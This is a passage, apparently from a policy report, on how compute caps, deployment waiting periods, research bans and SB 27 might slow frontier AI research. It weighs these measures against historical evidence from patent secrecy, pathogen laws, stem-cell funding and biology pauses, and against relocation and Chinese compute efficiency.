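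In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude from their result that his proposals, as they stand, would not provide that much time. This seems right for a wait of 60 to 90 days, although the agency he has in mind could extend that wait. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested nine months, and Lifland still recommends a longer wait than Amodei does.

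Because a compute cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has most of its effect later, a regulator might want both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post from the AI Futures Project, elifland and romeo (2026) prefer this combination (a "deployment lag" is a waiting period). If only one were possible, they would lean slightly towards the cap, though they say they may well change their minds. Both rules depend on knowing what a developer's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer could defeat almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

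### Restrictions on research itself

Caps and waiting periods leave researchers free to choose what they work on. A research restriction does not, since it bans or supervises specified kinds of research whatever the compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers five kinds:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
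- training methods that spread the work over many sites, or that suit widely available hardware;
- forms of AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Improvements to frontier methods are clearly core research. A new training algorithm that halves the compute needed would count, even if the experiments behind it were small. But the wording also covers making existing models cheaper to run, which is closer to product engineering.

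The other kinds of research are on the list largely because they could undermine the rest of the treaty. Inspectors who look for large data centres would miss a training run spread over hundreds of small ones. A limit in FLOP might do little to restrict AI that worked on different principles. Better chips would let a smaller, more easily hidden installation do the same work. Restricting chip research would also extend the rule beyond AI laboratories to the semiconductor industry.

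A division of the treaty's governing body would classify all of this research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The draft does not fix the line between the two, and the division could move it or redefine the categories as conditions changed or when researchers asked.

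Readers therefore cannot work out from the draft how much research would stop. If the division classified most work on training methods as controlled, the main effects might be paperwork and a loss of secrecy. If it banned that work, core frontier research would largely end, at least in the open. Scher and colleagues clearly intend something close to a ban, since they want the treaty to be able to hold back superintelligence for decades if necessary.

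Scher speculates that criminalisation would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, which is the only figure for the effect. Scher reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that forbidden research would carry a stigma and perhaps a prison sentence, and that investors would withdraw their money. Scher says the figure depends on how credible enforcement is, and the draft leaves enforcement to each country.

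If "effort" means both labour and research compute, Greenblatt's formula implies that the pace would also fall to between 1% and 10%, and a year's progress would take 10 to 100 years. Nobody has tested the formula on a cut close to that size. The estimate also seems to depend on people still doing most of the work.

Small hidden projects would be hard to find. Scher knows of no method that would reliably detect every cluster of fewer than eight H100s. Testing ideas at scale takes far more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

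The American experience with nuclear science suggests that a broad restriction on research may not keep its original form. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy under government control from the moment anyone produced it. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry. Courts have not settled whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face the same free speech challenge in the United States, and the challenge would be stronger because AI research has many more peaceful uses.

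### SB 27 as draft legal text

The clearest attempt to turn these ideas into law is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, which California state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. It combines a research compute cap with a waiting period. The bill is relevant here, though it is not an international norm, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. Its text also shows what legislators have to define before such rules can work. Becker said that AI is "just moving too fast" and that competition is pushing safety checks aside (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

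According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), both limits would take effect on 1 April 2027 and apply only to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay. The cap would limit the percentage of the company's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.

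The waiting period would start at the developer's last change to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Until the period ended, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or its output to make material improvements to frontier designs or training methods. Because any change to the weights would restart the waiting period, the bill appears to close the loophole that Amodei's wording leaves for small steps.

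The bill leaves blank both the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait, so nobody can yet calculate its effect. Lifland and colleagues say the bill might, "quite optimistically", delay research by a year or so. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also list many ways it could fall short.

Their main concern is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Methods have improved so quickly that a new model trained just below the threshold can probably already outperform the larger, older models that developers could still use during a wait of several months. A developer could use the smaller model in its research immediately. The developer might also avoid the cap, because the $1 billion test counts only spending on models above the threshold. Lifland and colleagues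 recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

A developer could also leave the work to others. A start-up too small for the bill to cover could buy access to a new frontier model on the day it went on sale, use it for research immediately, and pass the results back to its developer.

The bill would require covered developers to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and compute use, but independent verification would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines. The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves that percentage blank.

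Even the bill's starting date may be too late for its purpose. Lifland and his co-authors' median forecasts for the full automation of AI research range from May 2027 to later that year.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could add limits on the rate of progress or require that a minimum share of compute be used for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The office could use these powers to make the rules much stricter than the bill's initial limits, or it might never use them.

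People who worry about AI risk disagree about parts of the bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He reports that a commentator known as Roon likes other provisions but has doubts about limiting research to a fraction of a company's compute.

Legislators have barely begun to consider the bill, and a federal law could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, that would set aside state laws on AI model development for three years. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package California lawmakers announced with SB 27 also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

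### If every leading country adopted the same rule

A rule in one country can slow that country's developers for as long as it lasts, but it can delay the world's first model of a given capability only by about the length of their lead, because a rival would then build it first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

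On these figures, the United States could adopt a 60–90-day wait by itself and still be ahead when AI research became fully automated, because the modelled delay of two months is shorter than its lead. A 15% research compute cap has a modelled delay of a year, which is longer than that lead. Stricter rules therefore depend more on other countries adopting them too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and concludes that this probably requires an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he rejects a pause and insists that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

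A rule in one country is more effective, or at least less damaging to that country's lead, than the six-month figure suggests, for two reasons. First, American restraint would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, as *How to pace the US frontier* argues, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. Second, months may not be the right measure of the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. As AI does more of the research, that compute can increasingly replace both researchers and time.

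This advantage would also give an American negotiator reason to prefer a percentage limit and a Chinese negotiator reason to prefer a fixed ceiling, even if they agreed on how much to slow down. If both countries limited research to 15% of their developers' compute, American developers would still have about nine times as much research compute as Chinese ones. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would give both countries the same ceiling and take away much of the benefit of having more chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead.

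Under a waiting period like SB 27's, a developer could sell access to its new model while still waiting to use that model in its own research. A foreign competitor could then buy access and use the model for research first. This gap would remain if every leading country applied the rule only to a developer's own models. Closing it would take a common rule that also stopped developers from using one another's new models for research until the wait was over.

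## Unintended delay from reviews, licences and secrecy

Safety rules can slow research that nobody meant to slow. A government may only want to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or letting someone steal it, and have no objection to the company's hundreds of ordinary experiments. But researchers running those experiments may still have to wait for approval, or spend time on paperwork and security. The rules may also stop them from sharing results, or keep some of them off a project. And if researchers can't tell exactly what the law forbids, they may drop work that it allows.

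Nobody has measured how much reviews, licences and secrecy have slowed core AI research. Most AI rules are too new, and the leading companies publish too little about their experiments for an outsider to tell a delayed project from a failed one. There is better evidence from biology and patent law, where researchers have compared restricted work with similar unrestricted work.

### Waiting for approval

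How much a wait slows research depends on whether researchers have other work to do in the meantime. If each experiment takes four weeks and needs an approval that takes two, a doctoral student with a single project finishes an experiment every six weeks instead of every four, so her pace falls by a third. A laboratory with several projects can work on one while another awaits approval. It gets its first result two weeks late but then finishes about as many experiments as before, unless each experiment depends on the result of the last.

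AI researchers can repeat experiments quickly, so a fixed wait slows them proportionally more. If an experiment takes three days, a two-week approval makes the cycle more than five times as long, and AI agents that shorten experiments further would increase that multiple. A large company can reduce the effect by running many experiments at once, but a student with one idea and a small allocation of chips can't.

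A review need not delay research if work can continue while it is under way. Anthropic, for example, did not need METR's permission to run experiments during the 11-week assessment.

American patent records from the Second World War show the difference between a review and a restriction. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a programme in which officials screened patent applications for inventions that might help the enemy. They ordered more than 11,000 applications into secrecy, which stopped the patent office from examining them and barred the inventors from disclosing their inventions. They reviewed roughly 19,000 others without ordering secrecy.

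Gross compared patent applications placed under secrecy orders, and those screened but released, with other patents of the same technical class and filing year. For applications from 1940 and 1941, secrecy orders added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent, doubling the usual time. Applications that officials screened and released took no longer than those they never screened, so the screening itself seems to have caused little delay, at least when the answer was favourable.

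Secrecy orders were hard to reverse. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but lifting it early required all four to agree and took two to six months. Inventors could not appeal. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, since the public would blame it for approving a model that did harm but would seldom hear about an experiment that never took place.

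The wartime result applies best to AI reviews that run alongside research, such as audits. It applies poorly to licences required before a training run, because a patent applicant could keep inventing during screening, while a developer without a licence would have to postpone the run. No published figures show how long developers wait for such approvals or how much of that time they spend on other work.

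### Staff time and security

Compliance also takes time and money after approval. The closest case that has been measured is American research on dangerous pathogens. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed two laws that tightened control over "select agents", which are listed microbes and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories had to register, secure their buildings, keep inventories and accept inspections, and staff needed government clearance.

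Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, reviews the effects of the laws. Stephen Morse works at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee behind the original, milder rules of the 1990s, so he does not oppose such rules in general. The main figures come from a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover. The last column is calculated from their counts.

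| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (no special rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can explain only part of the rise. Allowing for that trend, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. These figures probably still overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the laboratories were doing, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal studies under high containment. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants, and a sudden large increase in funding would probably have produced fewer papers per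 dollar in any field.

Congress increased funding for research on the two pathogens so much that the number of papers rose markedly, and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. The laws therefore seem to have made research less efficient without reducing total output, because the government paid the difference. Dias and colleagues compared averages before and after 2002, so their figures don't show whether laboratories later became more efficient as they got used to the rules.

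In a survey in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of the select agent researchers who responded said they had spent research funds on the required security upgrades. Others complained in 2006 about bureaucracy and the tedium of counting samples. Some agencies added stricter rules, so a military laboratory could face two sets of requirements for the same microbe. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that select agents needed regulation.

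The leading AI companies could cover such costs much as Congress did, by spending more. They also have commercial reasons to guard their models and record their experiments, so a rule requiring this would add less to their costs than the pathogen laws added to a university's. AI researchers also don't need high-containment buildings or animals, so we can't assume that an AI security rule would multiply the cost of research by two or four.

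Universities and small laboratories resemble the pathogen researchers more closely. If a rule required one full-time compliance officer, a university group of five on a fixed grant would lose a fifth of its research labour. A company with 1,000 researchers would probably hire someone new, and would lose only 0.1% even if it reassigned a researcher. Greenblatt's exponents imply that the university group's research would slow by about 12% if its compute stayed the same, while the company's would slow by less than 0.1%.

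The nearest thing to evidence from AI circles is an anecdote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). The researcher Katja Grace ran a survey under European data law and the ethics rules for research on people. She estimates that dealing with the rules added "maybe more than half" of the project's effort, though she says she may have misunderstood them. This was one survey, and hardly core research, but like most doctoral students, she had no legal department to tell her which parts of the law she could ignore.

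### Limits on people and funding

Some rules slow research by limiting who may do it. The pathogen laws barred people with certain criminal convictions from working with select agents. They also barred most nationals of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents. Everyone else who needed access had to pass a security check. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people.

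The effects of these checks are hard to separate from those of the rest of the law. Dias and colleagues found that scientists left select agent research at a higher rate than before, but found no such increase among researchers studying the control bacterium. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. In interviews, most scientists said they were working with more partners than before, though restrictions on sending samples and admitting visitors to the laboratory slowed the collaboration.

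A nationality rule could do more damage in AI, because American companies and universities employ many researchers from abroad, including from China. Universities would probably suffer most, since a large company could move a foreign employee to another project or country, while a professor might lose a foreign student altogether. Nobody has measured how clearance rules like those for pathogens affect AI research.

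Governments can also restrict research by attaching conditions to its funding. The best-measured case is human embryonic stem-cell research in the United States. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private money, but had to keep that work separate from federally funded research. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of raising the money and setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, a brain researcher at the Salk Institute, said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

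Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the policy prevented. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important papers from before the policy, separating American authors from those elsewhere. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates, but the policy affected only stem cells. If American stem-cell research fell behind the rest of the world while American research on RNA interference did not, the policy was a likely cause.

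In 2002 and 2003, American output relative to other countries was 59% below what the comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 it averaged 29% below that prediction, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer find a statistically significant gap. American research therefore took about six years to recover.

Rich institutions recovered sooner. Output fell by about 33% on average at the top 25 American universities and by 46% at other institutions. The top universities had almost caught up soon after 2003, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Few universities had that option, and even Harvard needed several years to find the money and build separate laboratories.

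Some of the work moved to other countries or to collaborations with foreign scientists. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. This is consistent with American scientists relying on partners in countries where cells were easier to get. Another comparison of publication trends found that the policy also encouraged independent research in countries without such limits.

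The 59% compares the United States with everyone else, so it does not measure a loss to the world's research. It would be large even if every missing American paper had appeared in Singapore or Israel instead. The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, only the American fall in 2002 and 2003 stood out. They prefer RNA interference because stem-cell scientists could easily switch to animal cells, so the policy may also have changed research on those cells.

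Frontier AI research depends far less on federal grants than stem cell research did. If the US government put similar conditions on its research grants, companies that pay for their own experiments would barely be affected, while university groups would have to find private money or change topic. That might move more core research into companies, where outsiders can see less of it.

Stem-cell research in the United States recovered largely because private donors and foreign partners offered a lawful way around the policy. A legally binding international norm that applied to everyone, whoever funded the work, would close both routes, so the American recovery can't be used to predict how soon AI research would recover while such a norm lasted.

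### Limits on sharing results

Secrecy slows research by keeping scientists from building on each other's work. The wartime patent secrecy orders offer a rare chance to measure this effect. The government lifted nearly all of them on the same day, 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months.

Gross compared follow-on invention from secret patents with that from other patents of the same class and filing year, and checked whether the gap was larger for inventions kept secret longer. He measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier one. Among firms and inventors without contracts from the main wartime research agency, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but released showed no such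 pattern.

The loss came from other inventors. Longer secrecy did not change how often firms cited their own earlier patents, presumably because they knew what they had invented. It also had no detectable effect on the government's contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

Follow-on invention eventually recovered. The patents kept secret only briefly were more likely to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but the advantage then faded. Gross calls the missing work a "lost generation". Products seem to have followed a similar course. New chemical terms from secret patents hardly appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms.

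Firms that had received many secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the effect lasted at least until 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. The affected firms may have moved to other research, or continued in the field and relied on trade secrets. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms reduced their patenting less, even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

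The secrecy orders limited the spread of the inventions, as the government wanted. New technical words from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended. A government considering secrecy for AI methods could therefore expect some protection in return for the lost research.

In AI, a secrecy rule would do the most harm to people outside the leading companies. Those companies already keep many of their methods secret, and their researchers could go on building on their own results, as the wartime firms did. A university group or start-up that relies on published work would have less to build on. For example, Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-2 in early 2019. A two-and-a-half-year secrecy order would have kept the Transformer secret until the end of 2019.

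The delay is probably shorter in AI than in wartime engineering, mainly because other researchers might find the same idea in the meantime. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first reasoning model, which it previewed in September 2024, but four months later DeepSeek released R1 with an account of its own method. Unlike one company's secrecy, the publication ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would suppress the rediscovery as well as the original.

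No one has estimated how much secrecy slows AI research, even though companies have practised it for years. Outsiders can't count the ideas researchers would have had from reading papers that were never published.

### Lawful work near an uncertain line

When penalties are severe and the limits unclear, careful people avoid even some work that is allowed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes one of the first prosecutions under the new pathogen laws. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, had saved anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that might rule out the military career he wanted. The magazine also reported fear among prominent American biologists.

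Morse reports that many researchers worried that an accidental violation would harm their careers. More than one well-known scientist announced that they would give up select agents rather than meet the legal requirements. Two critics of the rules suggested that many laboratories destroyed their collections of microbes instead of registering them. Morse replies that nobody knows how many collections were lost, and that laboratories may have given some up for lack of money. The fear seems real, but it is unknown how much research it prevented.

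The stem-cell figures hint that uncertainty can do as much harm as a rule. In 2001, American output was already about 51% below the level that the comparison predicted, although Bush did not announce his policy until August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. After the 2000 election, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had stopped evaluating proposals for such work. Scientists may have held back because they did not know what the policy would be. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may explain some of the decline. The early fall might also mean that something else was holding American research back, in which case their estimates of the policy's effect in later years are also too high.

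A precise limit can also discourage people from approaching it if crossing it is expensive. French law requires companies that reach 50 employees to create a works council with a minimum budget of 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) compared the patents of companies of different sizes and found a sharp dip in innovation just below the threshold. It also found that when foreign demand for a company's exports rose, which normally leads to more patents, companies just under 50 employees responded much less than others, apparently because success would have pushed them over the threshold.

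Aghion and colleagues used these patterns and a model of the economy to estimate that the rules reduce total innovation in France by 5.7%. In an earlier draft, they estimated a 5.8% loss, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimate describes a lasting loss, since the rules are permanent. But the loss fell only on incremental patents. Companies still pursued radical ideas, perhaps because only a big success was worth the extra duties.

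The 5.7% figure comes from labour law and should not be applied to AI, but AI companies could easily respond to a threshold in the same way. Under SB 27's $1 billion spending threshold, a company spending $950 million would have a reason to stay below the limit. It might hold back if it expected its next model to be a small improvement, but probably not if it expected a breakthrough, so the most important core research would be largely unaffected. If SB 27 becomes law, economists could look for a cluster of companies just below the threshold, as they did in France, but only a handful of developers spend anywhere near that much.

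Most proposed AI rules set limits that are less precise than a headcount. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, ask what it would mean to require AI to be "safe" or "fair", and who would decide. They conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits, because rivals would use the time to catch up. They do not measure how much research a treaty would prevent, and their point about vagueness supports writing better definitions as much as it supports rejecting treaties.

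Uncertainty about which research will be allowed is a serious problem for anyone who has to commit to a topic years ahead. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the line between controlled and banned research could move, so a doctoral student choosing a four-year project would be wise to stay well away from it. A large company could ask its lawyers or the regulator, and reassign its staff if the answer was no. Any official record of what a rule had stopped would miss researchers who avoided a topic, because they would never have applied for permission.

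### What two pauses in biology delayed

Advocates of AI restraint often point to the pause on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-replicating DNA, and the second as joining self-replicating DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, later the site of the 2017 conference on AI principles, and replaced most of the halt with safety rules. The NIH turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

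Some scientists had predicted that safety precautions would hinder research. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale warned that they would reduce the number of grants and lengthen the search for ways to control cancer. He said, "It behooves us to accept some risk" (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

The halt lasted about seven months. The guidelines lasted longer, and the NIH was slow to revise them, partly because members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulator. It relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s, after the feared accidents had not happened. One later assessment judged that the halt and the guidelines together set the field back by two or three years at most. This is an informed opinion, since there was no similar field without the rules to compare against. It is consistent with the field's later progress. Scientists working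 with Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it by 1982.

In other respects the field was unlike AI. It was small, its members had proposed the pause themselves, and most of them depended on grants that the NIH could withdraw. Companies were only beginning to take an interest. Today's AI companies fund their own research and have billions of dollars at stake, so a similar request from a group of scientists would carry much less force. Two or three years would also be a long delay in AI, longer than the one year that Larsen and Dean expect from a deliberate cap on research compute. The example therefore offers some reassurance that a field can recover, but much less that it would recover quickly.

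Later pauses affected gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, usually to learn how it might evolve. In January 2012 leading influenza scientists voluntarily agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making bird flu spread between mammals, but it lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

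The 2014 pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. Some of the ten aimed to give mice a form of MERS so that scientists could test treatments, which was not what had alarmed most critics. The remaining projects lost up to three years. There seems to be no controlled estimate of how much this delay set back virology, or of how much the researchers achieved on other topics in the meantime.

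This case is closer to AI in one way, because officials had to define dangerous research by its likely results and at first included too much. An AI rule against research that "might greatly increase capability" would have the same problem. But it would affect the work differently, because virologists could not easily do the experiments without public money and special laboratories, while many AI researchers can test an idea on a few chips.

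Both pauses ended within a few years because someone changed the rule, but rules aren't always revised that quickly. Grace gives the example of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines in the 1970s, and the ban lasted until the 2000s. Nobody can say how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, since trials might have failed, but the ban stopped researchers from finding out for about three decades.

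## Relocation, catch-up and rebound when research is restrained

A rule that slows AI research in one country may slow the world's research by much less, or by nearly as much. Developers can move work abroad, and those who stay can learn to manage with less compute. Rivals elsewhere can continue, though they may also slow down if they had been learning from the country that adopted the rule. When the rule ends, chips that accumulated while it was in force may let everyone recover some of the lost time.

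### Moving research abroad

American stem-cell researchers turned to foreign partners when their government restricted funding. No country limits AI research in that way, so AI developers have not yet had the same reason to leave home. But Chinese companies have moved computing to foreign data centres, where they rent Nvidia chips that American export controls stop them from importing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

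The American licensing rule of 19 November is meant to stop this, which earlier controls could not do by themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can follow chips through third countries and into cloud services, but give them no way to do it.

Even when a restriction works, others can still use the chips. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October. If the new rule contributed to that fall, it made research slightly cheaper for everyone outside China.

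An international agreement would have similar trouble with any country that stayed out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, describes several ways research could move there. So few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of emigrants might transform a small programme. A company could secretly open a laboratory where there were no inspectors. Firms outside the agreement could also undercut those inside, giving the latter a reason to lobby their governments against joining.

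The team's main answer is to deny chips to outsiders. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The team argues that if China, the United States and its close allies all joined, nobody else could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

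The draft treaty would also forbid members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while those who stayed could get funded posts in safer research. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters, and members might stop buying AI services from countries that refused.

These measures should work better against large training runs than against the search for new ideas. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. A few emigrants could probably obtain that many, but they would struggle to test their ideas at scale. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects that a country with little compute would need many years to achieve this.

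Hidden chips might not get a covert project very far either. About 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. On Greenblatt's exponents, a covert project with all of the remaining 1% would advance at about 13% of the pace of a project with the other 99% and the same amount of labour. If AI did all the labour, the figure would be about 1%.

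### Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

Developers who can't get more compute may find ways to need less. The main test has been in China, where American controls have restricted access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models using H800 chips, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with the controls.

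Chinese laboratories have also greatly reduced the computation needed for attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each piece of text to all the others. Attention requires a lot of computation when the text is long. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said Chinese algorithms had reduced the complexity of these calculations roughly tenfold. He thinks Chinese researchers looked for such methods because they were short of compute, while American laboratories at first used more chips (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

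*美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (Huxiu, May 2026) is an account by visitors from the American AI industry who toured 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. They put China's usable AI compute at an eighth of America's, and its models six to eight months behind. The usual relationship between compute and capability would predict a gap of more than two years. The visitors calculated that Chinese laboratories were getting four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as that relationship implied.

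Better methods probably explain only part of that difference, because the calculation counts anything that raised capability without using Chinese compute as Chinese efficiency. That includes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September the FBI and two other American agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies had been distilling American models on a large scale since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports. If they are true, some of the compute behind Chinese models was American. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls for this reason.

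tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capability into two parts. Some is homegrown, from China's own compute, talent and data. The rest derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and so on. Only the homegrown part would be sure to keep growing if American developers slowed down.

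Recent reports suggest that the restrictions do slow Chinese developers. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule on overseas chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tencent has also said that its next model will be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

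The accounts of Z.AI and Moonshot come from anonymous sources, and the one about Moonshot is a forecast. We also can't use them to estimate how much research changes when compute does, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its compute is overseas. Meanwhile, Z.AI has kept developing models. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with about three or four times as many parameters.

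*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and argues that controls may have strengthened the companies they were meant to hold back. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But those firms make chips, so losing foreign suppliers or competitors could give them new customers. An AI laboratory that loses its chips gets no such benefit. Spending and patents also measure a company's effort, which may rise because its work has become harder.

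The controls seem most likely to have slowed Chinese AI research, but by much less than the shortage of chips alone would suggest. A common international limit would give every developer the same reason to look for efficient methods, and perhaps more people would find them. But followers would no longer have an unrestricted leader whose models they could distil.

### Learning from a slower leader

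Followers learn from leaders in legal ways too. They read papers, try published models and hire people who have worked for competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and frequent job changes carry knowledge between companies and countries. This spread of methods and results is called diffusion. When the leader slows down, there is less new knowledge to spread.

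Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months in August 2026. Allowing for diffusion, they estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. That is about twice the six months in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and both figures are judgments.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this reasoning into a model of two rival countries. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind, and its capability rises at this rate:

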